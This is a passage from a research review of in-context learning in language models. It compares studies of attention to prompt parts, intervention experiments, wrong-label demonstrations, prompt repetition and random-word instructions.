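In both models, the separators (the blank lines between parts) had the highest average, followed by labels, inline instructions, and then the demonstration inputs and task instruction. The authors say this agrees with earlier work on BERT, which found that many heads concentrated on separators. But that work measured weights, and Kobayashi and colleagues had found that BERT's separators did not stand out when measured by norms. The 2024 ranking is therefore new and rather surprising. It may depend on averaging per token, since a separator is only two line breaks long.

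OPT-30B paid 5.4 percentage points less attention to separators than GPT-J-6B did, 3.5 points more to inline instructions and 2.3 points more to demonstration inputs. When random words replaced the instructions, GPT-J-6B's attention moved from separators and labels towards the demonstration inputs and the random inline instructions, while OPT-30B's moved away from the random words and towards the separators. Shivagunde and colleagues conclude that bigger models pay more attention to relevant parts of the prompt.

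The evidence for this is thin. GPT-J-6B and OPT-30B come from different developers, so they differ in more than size. The GPT-J-6B figures average 100 prompts, ten from each dataset. The OPT-30B figures average only 30, because the researchers saved computing time by limiting the larger model to three datasets with short prompts (CoLA, Twitter Emotion and TriviaQA). Prompt length and type of task could both change the averages. Measuring GPT-J-6B on the same three datasets would have removed this difference with little extra work.

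The researchers also used only prompts that the model had answered correctly, so these figures can't show whether attention differs when a model fails. The prompts a model answered correctly with real instructions may also differ from those it answered correctly with random words. The shifts in attention don't correspond to the scores in any simple way. Random words lowered OPT-30B's score by 5.1 points, although it gave them less attention, and lowered GPT-J-6B's by only 1.1.

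A deeper limitation is that measuring a contribution does not show whether the answer depends on it. In the 2019 BERT study, disabling two attention heads that seemed to track meaning did not lower accuracy on any task. Testing for dependence requires an intervention, which is a deliberate change inside the model while it processes the prompt.

### Evidence from interventions

Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) made such changes in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*. They studied Gemma-2 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, on five tasks it does well, such as naming a country's capital or putting a verb into the past tense. Each prompt listed inputs with their answers, followed by an input without one. For comparison, they made a second prompt that kept the separators but replaced every input and answer with random words.

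To test a connection between two positions, they replaced what the later position received from the earlier one with the corresponding values from the random-word prompt. They did this in every layer at once and left all other connections unchanged. If the model still answered correctly, its answer did not depend on the specific information that connection normally carried.

Cutting every connection that involved a separator, except the final one just before the answer, reduced accuracy only slightly. With ten examples in the prompt, accuracy fell from 99% to 92% on the past-tense task, from 88% to 85% on capitals, and by at most 8 points on the other three tasks. In the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2, no task lost more than 3 points. A high attention norm on separators therefore does not necessarily mean that they carry information about the task.

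They could still help by marking the layout. Bakalova and colleagues left the separators in the random-word prompt, so their test could not remove the signal that the text follows a repeated pattern. Bai and colleagues removed more by preventing the test example from attending to certain kinds of token. Hiding the cues and line breaks in the demonstrations lowered Llama 2 7B's score by 32.8 points on average. The line breaks were probably not the main cause, because hiding them together with punctuation and other minor words, while leaving the cues visible, lowered the score by only 2.5 points. Hiding the content words of the demonstration inputs lowered it by 3.8 points.

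The inputs can still matter despite that small loss, because their information can reach the answer indirectly. In Gemma-2, it travelled from each input to the label beside it, and from the labels to the position where the model answers. When Bakalova and colleagues replaced the contributions from the labels with ones from random pairs, the model largely lost the ability to do the task. Contributions from different but valid pairs for the same task worked as well as the originals. So the label positions carried information about which task to do, as well as the particular words at those positions. This may explain why labels ranked high in the 2024 measurements, and it means attention to a label can include indirect use of the input before it.

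These direct routes were not always enough. On the capitals task, accuracy was 41% when each example could pass on information only about itself, and it rose to 80% when neighbouring examples could also influence one another. Separators mattered more when the examples were ambiguous. On past-tense prompts in which seven of the ten verbs, like "put", had identical present and past forms, the full model still got 95% right. Removing the separator connections lowered its accuracy to 85%.

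In the same experiments, the researchers replaced the label contributions with ones from mismatched pairs, such as France with London. On four tasks the model failed, so it had been using the relation between input and answer. On the fifth, naming the sport that a person plays, it kept more than 90% of its accuracy. The presence of people and sports was enough to identify the task, even when the pairs were wrong. Of the five, this task is the most like classification, because its answers come from a limited set of familiar categories. The datasets in the 2024 study may have tolerated wrong labels for the same reason, though nobody has traced these connections in the models that Shivagunde and colleagues tested.

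## How other researchers received and retested the findings

### Direct responses

Few researchers seem to have responded to the study directly. De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, cites it in a single sentence as one of the papers that connect a model's size with its sensitivity to meaning. De Wynter adds in the same sentence that this sensitivity disappeared when the examples included instructions. It isn't clear which of the cited papers that remark refers to, but it doesn't fit the study's 2024 results. Random words lowered Llama-2-70B's score by 16.3 points even though every demonstration in those prompts had an inline instruction.

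De Wynter doesn't criticise the study or repeat its experiments. Nobody else appears to have rerun them with other demonstrations or wordings, although Shivagunde and colleagues warned that such changes might alter the results. Most of the relevant evidence comes from researchers who tested similar claims for reasons of their own.

### How much of the benefit is skill at the task

Long and colleagues, who do not cite the study, asked how much of the benefit of demonstrations comes from better judgement and how much from better-formed answers. They gave a model each question with and without five demonstrations, and sorted the answers into three groups. Some were outside the label space, such as "neutral" when only "positive" and "negative" were allowed. Others gave a permitted label in wording the scoring script didn't recognise, such as "no-entailment". The rest were valid, and were the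 only ones that could score.

The label space part of the benefit counts the correct answers a model gained by moving from outside the label space to a valid label. It subtracts the correct answers lost by moving the other way, then divides the result by the number of questions. The format part does the same for unrecognised wording. The third part, discrimination, covers only questions that received a valid answer both times. It is the number that went from wrong to right minus the number that went from right to wrong.

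The table gives averages in percentage points over nine classification datasets. The Llama 2 averages cover only seven because the model's safety training interfered with the two hate speech datasets.

| Model | Label space | Format | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 8.8 | 5.3 | 0.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 6.3 | 5.5 | 0.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 8.7 | 1.6 | −1.8 |
| Llama 2 13B chat | 10.8 | 2.8 | 0.1 |

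By definition, the three parts should add up to the total gain in accuracy, but the published figures add up to less. For ChatGPT, the parts total 14.9 points, while the reported gain is 19.3. The missing points could change the parts' proportions, but probably not their ranking.

The demonstrations changed some of the models' judgements, even though their average effect on discrimination was near zero. Of the questions that ChatGPT answered validly both with and without them, the demonstrations turned 13.1% from wrong to right and 10.4% from right to wrong. The effect also depended on the task. Three of the nine datasets appear in the 2024 study. On two of these, RTE and Medical Question Pair, ChatGPT's discrimination improved by 6.9 and 9.5 points. On the third, AgNews, all four models got slightly worse at telling the topics apart, which fits the view that Llama-2-70B's wide swings on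 AgNews in the 2024 study came from the form of its answers.

Long and colleagues also tested whether an instruction that lists the allowed answers has the same effect as demonstrations, as it should if demonstrations mostly show which answers are allowed.

| Model | Short instruction | Instruction listing the labels | Five demonstrations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 54.5 | 73.6 | 72.9 | 73.4 |
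| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 58.9 | 73.8 | 73.3 | 74.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.0 | 73.0 | 73.3 | 76.1 |
| Llama 2 13B chat | 57.1 | 63.2 | 73.9 | 74.8 |

A list of the labels helped three of the four models as much as demonstrations did. All four had been trained to follow instructions. The base models in the 2024 study got almost nothing right from instructions alone, even though many of those instructions listed the labels. This difference limits how far the 2024 results apply to the assistants most people use.

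### Wrong labels again

Long and colleagues also replaced the correct labels with wrong ones from the same label space. The models lost about 1 to 5 points of accuracy, much like most of the models in 2024. The share of answers that the demonstrations turned from invalid into valid hardly changed (from 18.7% to 18.3% for ChatGPT). Wrong labels reduced discrimination, but the demonstrations had added so little of it that the total barely changed.

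Long and colleagues found limits to this tolerance when they picked demonstrations that resembled the test question. Compared with its score without demonstrations, ChatGPT gained 22.0 points when given the five most similar examples and lost 17.5 when given the most similar examples whose answers differed from the test question's. The labels on those examples were correct, but the model tended to copy them. The four fixed demonstrations in each of the 2024 prompts would seldom have resembled the test item closely, so that study could easily have missed this effect.

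Before the study, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) found that predictions almost always depend on the labels in the demonstrations, and that models can learn new tasks from a prompt but have difficulty overcoming preferences acquired in training. Their results conflict less with the 2024 result than they seem to, because they examined the probabilities models assign to answers as well as the answers themselves. If wrong labels lower the probability of "Sports" from 0.9 to 0.6, the model still answers "Sports" and its accuracy stays the same.

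Models' errors also support a distinction between identifying the permitted answers and selecting the right one. Bakalova and colleagues examined the errors of Gemma-2 2B on a word-capitalisation task. When they disrupted the relation between inputs and answers but left the set of answers intact, the model's wrong answers were still capitalised words. The model produced tokens other than capitalised words when they disrupted the set of answers.

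### Repeating the question

Two studies of repetition reached opposite conclusions, and neither discusses *Deconstructing In-Context Learning*. In *Asking Again and Again*, Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2024) tested five models on 500 questions from each of three reading comprehension datasets. They used four prompt arrangements and included the question one, three or five times in each prompt. The largest gain was 6 points, for the small model Llama 3.1 8B when it had to answer from memory, but they found no statistically significant effect for any model, dataset or arrangement.

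In early 2025, Leviathan and colleagues tested the effect of repeating the entire prompt on seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They recorded 47 wins and no losses in 70 tests. They counted a difference as a win or a loss if its p-value was below 0.1, which is a lenient threshold. But if repetition had no effect, only about seven of the 70 tests would pass that threshold by chance, and those would include both wins and losses.

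The choice of statistical test may explain a little of the disagreement. Leviathan and colleagues used McNemar's test, which uses only the questions whose result changed between the two prompts. Under that test and threshold, Llama 3.1's 6-point gain, from 24% to 30% of 500 questions, would almost certainly have counted as a win. But a more sensitive test would not have shown a general benefit in the rest of Shaier and colleagues' results. Across the 60 comparisons that can be made from their published accuracies, asking five times rather than once raised accuracy in 19, lowered it in 26 and left it unchanged in 15.

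The choice of models does not explain the difference in results either, since both studies tested GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 improved when Leviathan and colleagues repeated the prompt, but in Shaier and colleagues' results it never improved with five copies of the question and got slightly worse in 10 of 12 comparisons. The two groups repeated different text and set different tasks.

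Leviathan and colleagues attribute their gains to the order in which these models process text. Each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so if a list of answer options comes before the question, the model processes the options without access to the question. In a second copy of the prompt, the options come after the first copy of the question, so the model can use the question when processing them. As this explanation predicts, the gains were larger when the options came first. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite also went from 21% to 97% on a task made for the purpose, in which the model is given 50 names and has to return the 25th.

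In a control experiment, padding the prompt with full stops to the length of the repeated version brought no improvement, which ruled out length as the cause. When the researchers asked the models to think step by step, repetition produced 5 wins, 1 loss and 22 ties. Those six wins and losses are not many more than the three or so expected by chance. The researchers had expected this result because models that reason often begin by restating the question.

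One result from Shaier and colleagues counts against a simple version of this explanation. They put the question both before and after the passage, so the model processed the passage with the question already in context. It did no better than when the question came only after the passage. Perhaps these tasks left little room for improvement, since the larger models already answered at least 96% of the questions in one of the datasets when given the passage.

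Neither study tests what Shivagunde and colleagues meant by repetition. In their prompts, the test input appears only once, however many demonstrations contain the inline instruction. Each additional copy of the instruction gives the model another example of what comes between an input and its label. The success of prompt repetition and the failure of question repetition therefore neither confirm nor refute the 2024 claim.

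### Random words in place of the task description

De Wynter's paper contains the experiment most similar to the 2024 random-word experiment. De Wynter gave four models nine artificial tasks, such as deciding whether a string of binary digits contains an even number of zeros, or whether a route through a maze is valid. The prompts had up to 100 solved examples. In the "word salad" prompts, de Wynter replaced the task description with random words and left the examples unchanged. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the tasks and the different numbers of examples.

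| Prompt | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o | Phi-3.5 MoE | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples with real description | 57 | 56 | 50 | 48 |
| Examples with random words | 32 | 43 | 39 | 44 |
| Examples only | 28 | 43 | 50 | 50 |

In these averages, random words did better than no description for GPT-4 Turbo, no differently for GPT-4o and worse for the other two models, so the averages do not show that random words help. The comparison is somewhat biased against random words, though, because their averages include prompts with no examples, which a model could hardly solve, and the examples-only averages do not.

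Accuracy also depended strongly on the number of examples, which the averages don't show. With random words, it started low, sometimes at zero, and then rose about two and a half times as steeply as with the real description. De Wynter concludes that the two become equivalent with enough examples. The best average scores on most tasks came with 50 or 100 examples, far more than the four in the 2024 prompts. So Llama-2-70B might have lost less accuracy from random words if it had been given more examples.

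De Wynter gives a mathematical reason for the trend. If the description and the examples are independent evidence about the answer, the probability of an answer is proportional to a product of factors, one for the description and one for each example. With 100 examples, the description is one factor among more than a hundred.

Results with few examples again depended on the format of the answer. De Wynter, like Shivagunde and colleagues, gave no credit for an answer in the wrong format. On one maze task, prompts with no description averaged 9% with two examples, the worst result of any prompt, and 77% with 100 examples, the best. De Wynter attributes many of the failures with few examples to answers that the scoring program could not read.

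Random words lowered accuracy more when they were inside the examples. De Wynter also scrambled prompts that spell out intermediate steps, including the text of the examples, and average accuracy fell from about 46% to 23%. Even so, GPT-4 Turbo reached 76% with 50 scrambled examples on a task about adding and removing items from a stack.

A model can sort news by topic, one of the 2024 tasks, using what it learned in training, but it has to work out most of de Wynter's artificial tasks from the prompt. Good examples are therefore more valuable in de Wynter's tasks, which may exaggerate how quickly examples make the description unnecessary.

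### One strange instruction or many

Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, develop the idea of competing evidence into a theory of unfamiliar instructions, but do not discuss the 2024 study. They treat the model as if it were inferring which task from its training produced the prompt. An instruction is "unsupported" if training never paired it with the intended task. One example is "revert", which means "reply" in Indian English but mostly "undo" in coding training data.

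Let t* be the intended task, t a rival task and i an instruction used throughout the prompt. After N demonstrations, with inputs xₙ and labels yₙ, the evidence for the rival is

log [P(t | prompt) / P(t* | prompt)] = c + r(i) + Σₙ log [p(xₙ, yₙ | t) / p(xₙ, yₙ | t*)]

The term c covers the test input and how common each task was in training, and r(i) = log [p(i | t) / p(i | t*)] measures how strongly the instruction favours the rival. The sum has one term for each demonstration, and each term is negative on average, so it counts against the rival. The instruction contributes r(i) only once, even if it is repeated in every demonstration, because the copies are not independent evidence. As N grows, the sum outweighs r(i), and the error shrinks exponentially.

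If every demonstration has its own strange instruction, the single r(i) becomes a sum that also grows with N. Suppose each demonstration makes the intended task twice as likely relative to the rival. Ten demonstrations then outweigh a single instruction that favours the rival by 1,000 to 1, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. But if each demonstration brings a new instruction that favours the rival by 3 to 1, each addition cuts the odds of the intended task by a third. If the new instructions favour the rival by only 1.5 to 1, the odds of the intended task still rise, but slowly.

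The theorem for unsupported instructions depends on a strong assumption. If training never paired the instruction with the intended task, p(i | t*) is zero and r(i) is infinite. Tong and colleagues replace the infinite value with a finite one by extending the score smoothly from a familiar instruction to the unfamiliar one. They acknowledge that the training data do not determine this finite value, and that a real model follows the theory only if it stays close to their idealised model.

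They tested the prediction on Qwen3-235B, a large open model, with three-digit addition. The test question and its answer, 1345, stayed the same throughout, while the number of demonstrations rose from 1 to 50. In one version, the demonstrations used a plus sign. In another, they all used a multiplication sign but still gave the sum as the answer. In the last, each demonstration had an independently chosen multiplication, division or minus sign, again with the sum as the answer. They measured how much the log probability of each correct digit changed as they added demonstrations.

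The probability hardly changed with plus signs. With the multiplication sign, it changed a good deal at first and then settled. With varying signs, it kept jumping, with large spikes even when there were many demonstrations. This fits the theory, but the test covers a single sum and measures stability instead of accuracy, since a probability can settle at a low value as well as a high one. A multiplication sign is also misleading, whereas random words are meaningless and may not favour any particular rival.

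The theory also implies that some demonstrations are much more informative than others. "Japan, Tokyo" and "France, Paris" fit both "name the capital" and "name the largest city", while "Australia, Sydney" fits only the second. Tong and colleagues asked Qwen3-235B to name the sport associated with a country. Its accuracy was 20% with eight demonstrations that fitted several rules and 60% with eight that fitted only one. This is a reason to be cautious about the 2024 scores, which were measured with only one set of four demonstrations for each dataset.

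The theory gives no reason to expect extra copies of an instruction to help, which fits the small gains from further copies of the real inline instruction in 2024. It is harder to tell whether the random-word results fit, because Shivagunde and colleagues do not state whether the same words appeared in every demonstration. They call these inline instructions "repetitive text", which suggests that the words were the same. If they drew new words each time, only the layout was repeated, and GPT2-xl could not have found a label to copy by matching the words before it. Running the prompts first with the same words in every demonstration and then with new ones would show whether the words themselves have to recur.
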